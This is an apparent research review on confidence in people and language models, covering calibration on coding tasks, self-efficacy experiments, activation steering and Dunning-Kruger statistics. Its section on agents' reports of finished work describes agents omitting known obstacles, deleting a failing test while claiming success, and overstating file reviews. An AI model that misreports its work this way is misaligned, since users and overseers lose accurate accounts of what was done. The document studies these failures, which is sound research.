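Selecting tasks by agreement between models has a larger effect than selecting them by one model's results. Suppose ten models all have the chances of success in the table and succeed or fail independently. Nearly every task that all ten solve will be an 80% task, and nearly every task that all ten fail will be a 40% task. In an equal mix of these solved and failed tasks, the average estimate is about 60% and the success rate is 50%, so the apparent overconfidence grows to 10 points. The AUROC changes far more, from 0.71 on the full set to almost 1, because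 the selection removes nearly all the 80% tasks that a model failed and the 40% tasks that it solved. An AUROC from the contracts is therefore not comparable with one from all 1,140 tasks.

It is unclear how much this inflated overconfidence in the contract experiment, because a single pass or fail on each selected task does not reveal a model's real chance of passing it. This cannot account for the general finding, because every model was also overconfident in the first experiment, which used all 1,140 tasks. It also cannot explain why some models changed between the first contract and the ninth, since the mix of tasks was the same at every position.

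### Estimates during a long task

In their last experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, in which a model must fix a reported fault in a real software project. Most of the ten models (counting GPT 5.1 with and without reasoning as two) did not make better estimates as they got to know each task, although the researchers had expected them to.

Every Claude Sonnet model grew more overconfident as it worked. Only GPT 4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. AUROC was significantly higher at the end than after the first tool call for GPT 4o, GPT 4.1, o1 and GPT 5.1 without reasoning, but not for the other six. The models that used reasoning did no better than the rest.

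The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early on, then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first separated these from the tasks they went on to fail. Confidence on the failed tasks rose slowly but eventually caught up. Several Sonnet models then improved considerably when asked again after submitting their work.

The wording of the question might explain part of that late improvement. During the task, the model had to say whether it would fix the fault with its remaining tool calls. Afterwards, it read that the software would now be tested and had to say whether its changes had worked. As with Talsma's order effect in students, the timing of the question affects what information the model can use to answer. The model's earlier estimates also stayed in the conversation and could have influenced later ones.

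Tasks also differ in length, so when a model finished early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward to the 70th call. Otherwise the later averages would have covered only the unfinished tasks, which are probably harder. The drawback is that the average at call 60 includes many estimates from tasks that had ended long before.

Whatever the cause, a steady drift in average confidence indicates miscalibration. A calibrated model's estimate for one task should change with new evidence, but its average estimate over many tasks should equal the success rate at every stage. If a model can expect its confidence to fall 10 points by the end, it should lower its estimate now.

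Kaddour and colleagues found a drift in the opposite direction on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, using separate runs of the same model as judges.

| Model | Success rate | Estimate at 25% of steps | At 50% | At 75% | Finished change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

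Confidence fell during the work, and for Claude Opus 4.5 it fell below the true success rate. But this drop was almost useless for spotting failures, because average confidence on tasks that eventually succeeded stayed within 5 points of average confidence on tasks that failed.

Claude's average confidence then rose again, from 17% with three quarters of the work done to 61% for the finished change. The judge of unfinished work saw the steps taken so far and was told to look for signs of confusion, while the judge of finished work saw a tidy change to the program. Much of the rise and fall may therefore come from what each judge saw and what the instructions mentioned.

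This makes it hard to say why the results differ from those of Barkan and colleagues, whose Sonnet models grew more confident. In that experiment, the model doing the work gave the estimates itself, but the models, the tasks and the measure of progress also differed. Finding the reason would require asking the same models both kinds of question on the same tasks.

### Is it better to ask before or after?

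Kaddour and colleagues found slight signs that models' estimates are worse after a task than before it, even though a finished answer gives a model more to go on. Estimates made before the work had an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini. Estimates made after it had 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, though all three are in the same direction.

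Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking change makes the model overconfident. In one case, the advance estimate was 45%, because the task depended on knowing the exact name of a setting in other software. The model raised its estimate to 82% after seeing the finished change, which looked sound but failed. When they told the judges to look for bugs, AUROC recovered to 0.64 for Claude and rose to 0.57 for Gemini. For GPT, the instruction lowered all the estimates by about the same amount, which doesn't help find the failures.

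The Sonnet models that improved on reflection are evidence on the other side. So is *EmbodiedMonitor*, a newer study by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) that followed eight models through simulated household tasks. Each model forecast the outcome before starting, revised its forecast during the task and reviewed the result at the end. The forecasts came closer to the actual outcome as the task went on.

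The simulator also recorded what was true at each step, so Yang and colleagues could check the models' judgements of their progress. If the task is to put a key on a table, picking up the key is progress and dropping it on the way is a setback. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or moved an object without giving an error message. Models often missed setbacks and reported progress when nothing had changed, and they overestimated their progress most in the later stages. These mistakes accompanied unjustified rises in confidence about the final result. The Sonnet models might have made a similar mistake if they took the work they had done as evidence that it was succeeding.

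"Overconfidence" has a different meaning in this study. The models listed the requirements they expected to meet and gave the probability that the list was exactly right. A model that correctly predicts failure with 90% confidence does well on this measure, while in the other two studies 90% means the model expects to succeed.

### What agents report about finished work

In everyday use, people rarely ask an AI agent for a probability. They read its report on what it did.

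In two of the tests in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The accompanying safety document, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls these "known obstacles". Omitting a known obstacle is different from overconfidence, because a model that has come across the missing file may have an accurate picture of its work and still give a misleading report. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, which suggests that the models often had the information.

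*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that had to convert a set of software tests. It deleted one that kept failing and noted this in its private reasoning, but told the user that it had converted the tests. Zhang found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions.

Misleading reports are far more common in tests designed to provoke them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the Tara Research Team (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review collections of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not read every file. In 80.4% of those runs, or about 55% of all runs, its report claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. This rate doesn't conflict with Zhang's, because the Tara team counted any undisclosed gap in a task that invites shortcuts, whereas Zhang counted severe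 cases in ordinary work.

When agents misreport their work, they mostly overstate their success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which models build or improve other agents, compared final reports with the record of what had happened. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In this small sample, admissions of failure were therefore more trustworthy than claims of success.

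*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts false claims by type, and 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. This percentage covers only claims already found to be false, so it does not show how often agents' reports are wrong. Some of these claims may be honest misjudgements. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but had uploaded them to the wrong place.

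*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round of tests in which Epoch AI, a research group, tried models on its own staff's work. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set too low a limit on how much text they could write, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the other models' abilities, although its own setup had caused them.

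*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, yet models preferred their own output to better human work. This preference may reflect poor judgement rather than a bias towards their own work. A model with poor judgement of what makes a good chart will produce a poor chart and rate it highly, and would do the same if another model had made the chart.

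Having models judge one another's work can help separate these explanations. When Kaddour and colleagues did this, GPT rated its own program changes 23 points higher than those of other models, but Gemini rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own. GPT's changes succeeded 35% of the time, against 27% for Claude's and 22% for Gemini's, so some of the difference was deserved.

Written reports like these cannot show how overconfident a model is, because they contain no probabilities to compare with its success rate. A researcher could get those probabilities by asking the model, after its usual report, how likely it is that each requirement has been met. If the model reports a requirement as "done" but gives it a 30% chance of having been met, the report is misleading, though the model's judgement may be sound. An estimate of 95% for work that has failed would mean that the judgement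 itself was wrong.

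## Experiments that raise or lower confidence in people and in models

People who feel capable differ from people who don't in other ways, most obviously in ability. Even a single person or model may be more confident when the tasks are easier. An experiment can remove these differences by raising self-efficacy in people chosen at random, who will on average be as able as everyone else. If their performance later differs by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from what the researchers did. Earlier scores also can't create a false negative effect, as they can in a short series of repeated measurements, because chance determined whose self-efficacy was raised.

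It is harder to show that confidence made the difference. Researchers can change a belief only indirectly, by praising people, giving them false scores or setting them easier tasks, and any of these may change something else as well. Someone who hears that she scored 46 out of 50 may feel more capable, but she may also aim higher or be in a better mood. The same difficulty arises when researchers alter a language model's internal activity, instructions or training.

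### Raising and lowering self-efficacy in people

In 2002, Vancouver and colleagues raised the self-efficacy of 43 of 87 undergraduates who were playing Mastermind. These students did worse in the next game.

To find out why, the researchers asked another 104 students, between games, to rate their self-efficacy and how well they had taken in the earlier feedback. Students with higher self-efficacy overrated how well they had taken it in and were more likely to make logical errors. This fits Vancouver's explanation that players who feel capable stop thinking too soon. But the researchers measured self-efficacy in this group without manipulating it, so the evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect.

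Vancouver, More and Yoder (2008), in *Self-efficacy and resource allocation*, asked undergraduates to "nail" boards by clicking on squares that moved around a computer screen. The boards came one at a time and varied in size. Before each one, the students learned its size and chose how long to spend on it, from zero to 10 seconds. They had three minutes to nail as many as they could. The smaller the board, the less confident they were and the more likely they were to skip it. But when they attempted a small board, they gave themselves more time than for a large one.

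Low confidence therefore went with fewer attempts but more effort on each. A study that recorded only total time would combine these two effects.

Board size is a poor way to isolate confidence, though, because small boards are harder to hit, and the students may have allowed for that. The researchers also tried to change confidence without changing the boards, by varying the order of easy and hard boards during training. This explained only 3.6% of the variance in self-efficacy. Its effect on the time students allotted was negative, as Vancouver expected, but explained 0.5% of the variance.

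Many researchers had come to believe that the direction of self-efficacy's effect on performance depends on whether a study compares different people or follows one person. Vancouver, Gullekson and colleagues (2014), in *Finding a Between-Person Negative Effect of Self-Efficacy on Performance*, tested this by manipulating self-efficacy in different groups of people solving anagrams. Higher self-efficacy made people less motivated on each task and lowered the quality of their work, but they got through more tasks.

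Within each group, however, people with higher self-efficacy did better work, with an average correlation of .35, probably because good anagram solvers knew they were good. This positive relation largely offset the negative one between groups, so the correlation between self-efficacy and quality across all participants was negative but not statistically significant. The correlation can therefore be positive or negative, depending on whether people's confidence differs because of their ability or because an experimenter changed it.

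Beck and Schmidt gave working adults 25 minutes to divide between choosing stocks and solving mathematics problems, with a bonus for a high combined score. After a practice round of the stock task, they gave participants false scores, telling some that they had scored 46 points out of 50 and others that they had scored 22. The results below come from the 74 people who finished the study and passed attention checks.

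| | Told 22 points | Told 46 points |
|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy for the stock task (0–10) | 5.74 | 7.15 |
| Goal for the stock task (0–50) | 41.5 | 44.1 |
| Minutes planned for the stock task | 11.56 | 10.16 |

The false score raised people's goals as well as their self-efficacy. But a higher goal is a reason to spend more time, so it cannot easily explain why these people planned to spend less. A general lift in mood is also an unlikely explanation, because their self-efficacy and goals for the mathematics task did not change.

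This is good evidence that feeling capable reduces the time people plan to spend, but not that it affects performance, because the two groups' scores did not differ significantly on either task or in total. Beck and Schmidt instead estimated an indirect effect by combining the effect of the false scores on planned time with the relation between planned time and performance. But participants chose their own times, so that relation could have other causes. For example, someone weak at mathematics might do badly on that task and also prefer to spend the time on stocks.

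### How people might decide where to spend effort

These findings fit an account in which self-efficacy affects several decisions:

1. A person decides whether to attempt the task. If success seems out of reach, they skip it and spend no effort.
2. If they accept it, they judge how much time or effort it will take. The more capable they feel, the less they think they need.
3. They spend roughly that amount when time is short. When time is plentiful, feeling capable may instead lead them to aim higher and spend more.
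4. They stop when they believe they have done enough, which may be too soon if they have overestimated themselves.

On this account, effort is zero at low confidence, jumps to its highest level once the task seems worth attempting, and then declines as confidence grows further. Olenick (2017), in *Adapting for Success*, calls this the discontinuous model. Vancouver and Purl (2017), in *Computational Model of Self-Efficacy's Various Effects on Performance*, later used a computer model to address the positive and negative effects of self-efficacy on performance.

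Spending less effort on one task need not reduce a person's overall performance, because extra time on a task usually helps less and less. Suppose someone has 15 minutes for two tasks, and each task earns 6 points after 5 minutes, 9 after 10 and 10 after 15. If she spends all 15 minutes on the first task, she earns 10 points. If she feels capable and moves on after 10 minutes, she loses 1 point on the first task but gains 6 on the second, for a total of 15. A researcher who looked only at the first task would conclude that confidence had hurt her performance.

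Beck and Schmidt looked for this pattern in 70 students, who answered 42 mathematics problems from a college admissions test in six blocks of seven. About half of the students, chosen at random, had seven minutes for each block, and the rest had as long as they liked. Before each block, everyone rated their confidence in reaching each possible score.

When a student's confidence was 10 percentage points above their own average, they spent about 5 seconds less on each problem if time was short and about 12 seconds more if it was not. Spending up to 30 seconds on a problem greatly improved the chance of a correct answer, but spending longer than that helped little.

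For students with limited time, Beck and Schmidt estimated how confidence would affect scores through the time spent:

| Confidence compared with the student's average | Seconds per problem | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points lower | 56 | 59% |
| The same | 43 | 64% |
| 25 points higher | 29 | 59% |

Students who doubted themselves spent too long on each problem, and those who felt very capable rushed. But a change of 25 points is about three times the typical fluctuation, so the everyday effect would be smaller. The researchers randomly assigned the time limits but not the students' confidence. A student who was getting tired might expect a lower score and also start to hurry, which alone could produce the positive relation in the group without a time limit.

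The stock experiment also tested the role of scarce time. In an additional condition, only the stock task counted towards the bonus, so participants had no reason to save time for mathematics. If the theory were right, self-efficacy should have reduced their planned time less in this condition, or even increased it. Beck and Schmidt found no significant difference between the conditions, which did not support the theory. People may cut back when they feel capable whether or not they have a use for the time they save.

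### Bandura's objections to the experiments

Bandura wrote in 1982 that in his own causal tests, higher induced self-efficacy led to higher performance. The discontinuous model is consistent with this if much of the benefit comes from the decision to attempt a task. In Bandura's work on phobias, for example, the difficulty is getting people to approach a snake at all. Someone who feels capable enough to try will do better than someone who refuses, even if more confidence would reduce effort among those already willing.

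In his 2012 editorial, Bandura called a negative effect of self-efficacy "self-debilitating" and took this as a reason to doubt the findings. Beck and Schmidt replied that doing slightly worse on one task is no handicap if the time saved goes to another. Their reply shows that a negative effect on one task can be useful, but not that it was useful in Mastermind, where the students had no second task.

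Bandura also objected to the goals in these studies. Students in the 2008 experiment were told to do their best, and he argued that nobody can judge how far they are from such a vague goal. Vancouver's reply seems good. He answered that this was the goal for the whole session, while on each trial students had the clear goal of nailing the board, and the analysis compared one trial with another.

The 2002 experiments did not measure students' goals, and Bandura said they therefore could not test control theory. Vancouver had stopped asking about goals because he distrusted the answers in the 2001 study, and he added that players still have a goal when they aren't asked about it. The goal that matters most in Vancouver's explanation, thinking through earlier feedback, is difficult to measure directly. The closest measure the researchers had was a count of the logical errors that result from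 thinking too little.

Vancouver's answers deal with most of these complaints about method, but they leave a gap in the evidence. The 2002 experiment showed worse performance but did not measure effort directly, while the stock experiment showed less planned effort but no clear change in performance.

### Steering a model's confidence from the inside

Researchers can intervene in a model more directly than in a person. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. In *activation steering*, researchers add a second, fixed list of numbers to the activations and observe how the model's behaviour changes.

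Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steered Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave it 500 factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. To find an activation pattern for confidence, they chose questions the model had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it preferred its answer only weakly or not at all. The pattern was the difference between the two sets' average activations, which they added or subtracted to steer the model.

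Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest steering in each direction changed this greatly. The shares of right and wrong answers below follow from the published abstention rates and accuracy:

| Direction of steering | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 66.5% | 19.8% | 13.7% | 59.2% |
| High confidence | 7.0% | 49.9% | 43.1% | 53.7% |

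Steering had a large effect on whether the model answered. The fall in accuracy does not show that the model answered any particular question worse, because steering also changed which questions it answered. A model that answers nearly everything attempts more of the questions it finds difficult. Researchers would have to remove the option to abstain to find out whether steering affects the answers themselves. The experiment also does not test effort, since Gemma had to reply with a single digit and could not work longer on a hard question.

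It is less certain that the pattern represents confidence. Kumaran and colleagues chose the questions by comparing the model's preference for an answer with its preference for abstaining, so the pattern may partly represent how inclined the model is to pick option five. Adding it could make the model less inclined to abstain without making it more confident in its answer.

They tried to separate these possibilities with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. But Gemma always gave the most probable of the five options, one of which was abstaining, so a shift in probability away from abstaining is almost the same thing as abstaining less often. Anything that discouraged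 abstention would have produced a similar result, whether or not it affected confidence.

Other results in the study make it more plausible that confidence affects the decision to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues first asked OpenAI's GPT-4o the questions without an option to abstain and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. That probability predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty. Unlike in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, the probability came from a separate run, so the model could not simply have based its decision on a number it had just written.

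The confidence that models stated in words also helped predict when they would abstain, even after accounting for these probabilities. This held in all four models tested, but stated confidence was worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model's stated confidence can therefore help predict what it will do without being an especially good guide to whether it is right.

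### Encouraging and criticising a model

Bandura named encouragement from other people as one source of self-efficacy. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations*, tested whether encouragement works on models. They wrote 18 short messages and added them to the instructions for 23 tasks. Six were encouraging ("Your correct answer is much appreciated!"), six were provocative ("Show me the right answer.") and six were critical ("I'll be angry if you make more mistakes.").

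They tested GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, which are all several generations old. On nine of the harder tasks, the average accuracy of every model rose with every type of message:

| Model | No message | Encouraging | Provocative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 60.0% | 58.4% | 58.5% |
| LLaMA 2 | 23.6% | 26.3% | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| Vicuna | 22.7% | 24.9% | 24.2% | 24.6% |

Chen and colleagues also collected self-efficacy scores from GPT-3.5. Encouragement tended to raise them and criticism to lower them. If self-efficacy were responsible for the gains in accuracy, criticism should have lowered accuracy, but average accuracy rose with criticism too. Perhaps any extra sentence would have helped, which the experiment cannot rule out because it had no neutral message of similar length.

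Much of GPT-3.5's improvement comes from a single task, tracking seven objects as people swap them. Its accuracy on that task was 20.4% without a message and between 33.4% and 41.0% with one. On the other eight tasks, only encouragement made a noticeable difference. Average accuracy on those tasks was 61.1% without a message, 63.3% with encouragement, 60.6% with provocation and 61.3% with criticism.

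The results for individual messages give some support for a link between self-efficacy and accuracy. One of the critical messages sharply lowered GPT-3.5's self-efficacy scores and was also among the worst for accuracy, while one of the most encouraging did well on both. Bandura would predict this positive relation. But this comparison is between different messages, and a badly worded one could lower both self-efficacy scores and accuracy without either affecting the other.

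Chen and colleagues also divided the tasks by how well each model did without a message. GPT-3.5 gained 0.7 points from encouragement on its easiest tasks and 3.3 on its hardest. The researchers suggest that such messages make the model think more seriously about difficult problems, but they did not measure how much it thought. Regression toward the mean could explain part of the difference. Some tasks were in the hardest group because the original wording happened to suit the model badly, and almost any other wording would probably have raised the model's scores on them.

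### Training a model to state its confidence

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, changed models' confidence through training. They had small models attempt each school mathematics problem ten times and recorded the percentage of correct solutions. They then trained each model to state that percentage as its confidence after giving an answer. The training did not reward correct answers or any particular way of reasoning.

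Even so, the models began to reason differently. After training, a small Llama model checked its own work in 20% of its responses, up from less than 1.5%, and wrote much longer responses when its confidence was low. Its accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3% on new problems of the same kind, and from 41.2% to 56.6% on a harder set of mathematics problems.

The researchers repeated the training with random confidence labels. The resulting model got about 69.2% of the school problems right, and its responses averaged 239 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 227 for the untrained model and 289 for the model trained with the original labels. Most of the improvement therefore depended on labels that matched the model's real chances of success. This is a better control than any in the encouragement study, because both trained models had practised stating a number.

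The result looks like the second step of the human account, in which people who feel less capable put in more effort. But it does not show that low confidence caused the longer reasoning. The model stated its confidence only after it finished, so that number could not have affected the work. Hard problems might have caused both the long reasoning and the low confidence. Some internal sense of uncertainty could have influenced the reasoning from the start, but the experiment did not manipulate that separately.

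Jang and colleagues also tried training the model to state its confidence before reasoning, so that the stated confidence could influence the reasoning. Accuracy fell below its level before the training, and the fall was sharp unless the training also penalised the model for departing from its original way of responding. This shows that training a model to report its confidence before reasoning, rather than after, can affect its performance, but not whether high or low confidence caused the fall.

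In a further test, the researchers told the model that its confidence was low and that it should try another approach. On 159 problems where its stated confidence had been 0 or 10%, accuracy rose by about 55 percentage points. However, the instruction also gave the model a second attempt and advice on how to use it, and the researchers did not compare the result with simply asking for a second attempt.

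### Irrelevant text that shortens reasoning

The result closest to the full claim about people comes from an experiment that was not designed to change confidence. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave models difficult problems either alone or with unrelated material, such as passages of Shakespeare or an earlier conversation about another problem. The extra material shortened the models' reasoning by up to 74%.

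Accuracy sometimes fell only slightly even when the reasoning was shortest. In the 74% case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview answered 88.7% of a set of science questions correctly, down from 89.6%. The loss was greater on olympiad mathematics. With passages of Shakespeare placed before the problem, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote about half as much, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. In a closer analysis of gpt-oss-120b and a Gemma model, most of the loss was on medium and hard problems.

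Rodionov and colleagues then examined what the models were leaving out. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B wrote 12.4% less than usual before its first possible answer and 36.1% less after it, so it was mainly shortening the checks that normally follow an answer.

The researchers also took nearly finished solutions, removed the last 64 tokens and asked the model how confident it was in the work so far. For solutions it had originally written without extra material, it gave the highest confidence rating 62.0% of the time. When they put 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text in front of the same solutions, this rose to 90.4%. The irrelevant text also made the model more likely to finish immediately when it continued from identical partial solutions.

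Vancouver's account predicts this combination of higher confidence, less checking and lower accuracy. But the researchers manipulated the text, which could have affected confidence and checking separately. The model may have checked less because the setting was unfamiliar, and reported higher confidence for unrelated reasons.

Some evidence also suggests that reduced effort is not the full explanation. Rodionov and colleagues added "Wait, let's check everything again" to solutions that models had written with the irrelevant text in context. For Gemma 4 31B, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% when the text stayed and to 71.8% when they removed it. For another Qwen model, the corresponding figures were 67.8%, 68.5% and 69.3%. The same instruction led to longer and more successful checks without the irrelevant text.

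In another test, the researchers trained a small model called Olmo to keep reasoning at length despite irrelevant text. Its reasoning returned almost to its normal length, but its accuracy on problems containing that text rose by only 0.7 to 2.4 percentage points. Accuracy also rose by 1.6 points on problems without such text, so the extra reasoning recovered little of the accuracy the model had lost to the irrelevant text.

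### How close the models come to the human claim

The human claim has two links. Feeling capable reduces effort, and reduced effort harms performance. The experiments on models cover different parts of it:

| Experiment | Attempting the task | Effort | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues: steering | Many more attempts with high-confidence steering | Not possible to vary | Slightly lower among attempted questions |
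| Chen and colleagues: encouragement and criticism | Not measured | Not measured | Usually slightly higher with either |
| Jang and colleagues: training on confidence | Not measured | More when confidence is low | Higher after training |
| Rodionov and colleagues: irrelevant text | Not measured | Less | Lower, mainly on harder problems |

The steering result matches the part of the human account where confidence helps, which is the decision to attempt or skip a task. It is the strongest causal evidence among these results, although steering may partly affect the tendency to abstain. The results on effort resemble the rest of the account but do not establish it, because neither experiment changed confidence alone and then measured how hard the model worked.

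Researchers could test whether high confidence reduces effort in models, as has been claimed for people, by steering the confidence of a reasoning model that has to answer every question. The steering pattern should come from questions without an option to abstain, so that it cannot just represent a preference for abstaining. If the claim applies to models, steering towards high confidence should shorten the reasoning and lower accuracy on problems where the model would otherwise have caught a mistake. The researchers could then make the model reason for equally long with and without steering. If the gap in accuracy disappeared, reduced effort would explain it, and if it remained, the steering must have harmed the reasoning in some other way.

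A second version could give the model a fixed amount of reasoning to divide among several problems. People may cut back most when they have other uses for their time, and a model with no limit on its reasoning gains little by using less. With a shared limit, high confidence on one problem could lower the model's accuracy there and still raise its total score, as with the person who has 15 minutes for two tasks.

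## The Dunning-Kruger pattern in people and its statistical critics

Bandura and Vancouver disagreed about how confidence affects later performance. A separate dispute is about how well people judge their own past performance, and whether those who did badly judge it less accurately than those who did well.

### What Kruger and Dunning found

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) reports four studies of Cornell University students. In one, students rated how funny 30 jokes were and were scored on how closely their ratings agreed with those of professional comedians. The other studies used a logic test, a grammar test and a set of logic puzzles. Students then estimated their percentile rank among their fellow students, with 50 being exactly average.

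Kruger and Dunning split the students into quarters by score and compared each quarter's average estimate with its actual average rank:

| Test | Students | Bottom quarter: actual rank | Bottom quarter: estimate | Top quarter: actual rank | Top quarter: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12 | 58 | – | Too low |
| Logic | 45 | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
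| Logic puzzles | 140 | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

In three of the studies, students also estimated how many questions they had got right. On the 20-question logic test, the bottom quarter's average estimate was 14.2 and the top quarter's was 14.0. Their actual average scores were 9.6 and 16.9. Since the two groups' estimates were nearly equal, their errors differed because their scores did.

Kruger and Dunning attributed the bottom quarter's error to what they called a *dual burden*. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it, and for the same reason won't notice the mistake. They did not expect this for every skill, because a bad golfer can see where the ball went, and most people know they can't translate Slovenian proverbs.

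Kruger and Dunning thought that high scorers, by contrast, underestimated their rank because they assumed everyone else had done well too. To test this, they had the top and bottom quarters from the grammar study mark five classmates' tests. Afterwards, the top quarter raised its estimate of its own rank, but the bottom quarter did not lower its estimate.

In the puzzle study, Kruger and Dunning gave a random half of the students about ten minutes of training in how to solve such puzzles. The other half did an unrelated task. Everyone then went back over their own answers and estimated their results again. The bottom quarter had solved an average of 0.3 puzzles out of ten:

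| Bottom quarter | Estimated number solved, before | After | Estimated rank, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained (19 students) | 5.3 | 1.0 | 51 | 32 |
| Untrained (18 students) | 5.8 | 6.3 | 55 | No significant change |

The argument that followed often runs together three claims, which need different evidence:

- **The pattern exists.** Low scorers overestimate themselves more than high scorers do.
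- **Low scorers judge with more error.** They are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, or their estimates follow their real scores less closely.
- **Lack of skill causes the lack of insight**, which in turn produces the overestimates.

A plot of the four quarters shows only that the pattern exists, which hardly anyone disputes. Dunning (2022) makes this point in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* against critics who call the effect unreal. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) reply in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect* that they never denied the pattern. They complain that Dunning uses "Dunning-Kruger effect" sometimes for the pattern and sometimes for his explanation of it.

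### How ordinary error produces the pattern

The pattern compares a score with a difference that contains the same score. Call a person's self-estimate *S* and their score *P*, so that their error is *S* – *P*. The slope of a straight line relating error to score is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of *P*. Since the covariance of *S* – *P* with *P* is the covariance of *S* and *P* minus the variance of *P*, the slope is

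*r* × (SD of *S* / SD of *P*) – 1

where *r* is the correlation between estimates and scores and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If estimates and scores are equally spread out, the slope is negative for every correlation below 1. With a correlation of .3, it could be positive only if the estimates were more than 3.3 times as spread out as the scores.

That is impossible on a percentile scale. Percentile ranks have a standard deviation of about 29, and the standard deviation of ratings between 0 and 100 cannot exceed 50. Any correlation between the two below about .58 therefore guarantees a negative slope. In Kruger and Dunning's studies, the correlations between students' percentile estimates and their scores were all .40 or lower.

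The size of the errors at each end also depends on the average self-rating. Suppose the correlation is .3, the spreads are equal and people rate themselves at 65 on average. The expected self-rating of someone at percentile *P* is then 65 + 0.3 × (*P* – 50). For the bottom quarter, whose average rank is 12.5, this gives about 54. For the top quarter, at 87.5, it gives about 76. The first row below shows this case, and the others change one assumption at a time:

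| Correlation | Average self-rating | Bottom quarter's self-rating | Top quarter's self-rating | Bottom quarter's error | Top quarter's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .3 | 65 | 54 | 76 | +41 | –11 |
| .3 | 50 | 39 | 61 | +26 | –26 |
| .3 | 35 | 24 | 46 | +11 | –41 |
| 0 | 65 | 65 | 65 | +52.5 | –22.5 |

The pattern is strongest in the last row, where the self-ratings are unrelated to the scores. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) describes an earlier simulation in which Ackerman and colleagues produced a plot like Kruger and Dunning's from two random variables with a correlation of .19.

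Kruger and Dunning foresaw part of this objection. They accepted that regression toward the mean made some overestimation at the bottom inevitable, but argued that regression alone would make the errors equally large at both ends. The second row shows that they were right about the effect of regression alone. The better-than-average effect removes the symmetry by raising everyone's self-rating, which increases the error at the bottom and reduces it at the top.

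Plenty of evidence supports that effect. In surveys that Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008) cite in *Why the unskilled are unaware*, 42% of engineers at one company placed their work in the top 5%, and 94% of college professors said they did above-average work. Most people can be above average if a few do very badly, as with the number of accidents per driver. But this can't explain percentile estimates that average above 50, because accurate ones must average 50.

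Kruger and Dunning's humour study allows a rough check. Students rated themselves at the 66th percentile on average, and their self-ratings had a correlation of .39 with their scores. The published test statistics imply that the self-ratings had a standard deviation of about 18. If one straight line described everybody, self-ratings would rise by about a quarter of a point for each point of actual rank, and the bottom quarter, who averaged the 12th percentile, would rate themselves at 56 or 57. They actually rated themselves at 58. This is close to the line, so their 46-point error does not need an extra explanation that applies only to low scorers.

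That general tendency still needs an explanation. Regression toward the mean follows from a weak correlation, but it doesn't explain why students know so little about how they rank.

### What the ends of the scale add

Someone at the 12th percentile can underestimate their rank by at most 12 points but can overestimate it by 87. Magnus and Peresetsky think that limits like these explain the whole pattern.

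Magnus and Peresetsky asked 665 economics students in Moscow to predict their grade halfway through a statistics exam, with a bonus point for any prediction within 3 points of the grade. In their model, each student predicts the correct grade plus a random error, but the prediction has to stay between 0 and 100. A student who will score 95 can guess at most 5 points too high but up to 95 points too low. The reverse is true near the bottom of the scale, so on average high scorers predict too low a grade and low scorers too high a grade. Magnus and Peresetsky report that the model fits the data almost perfectly and conclude that no psychological explanation is needed.

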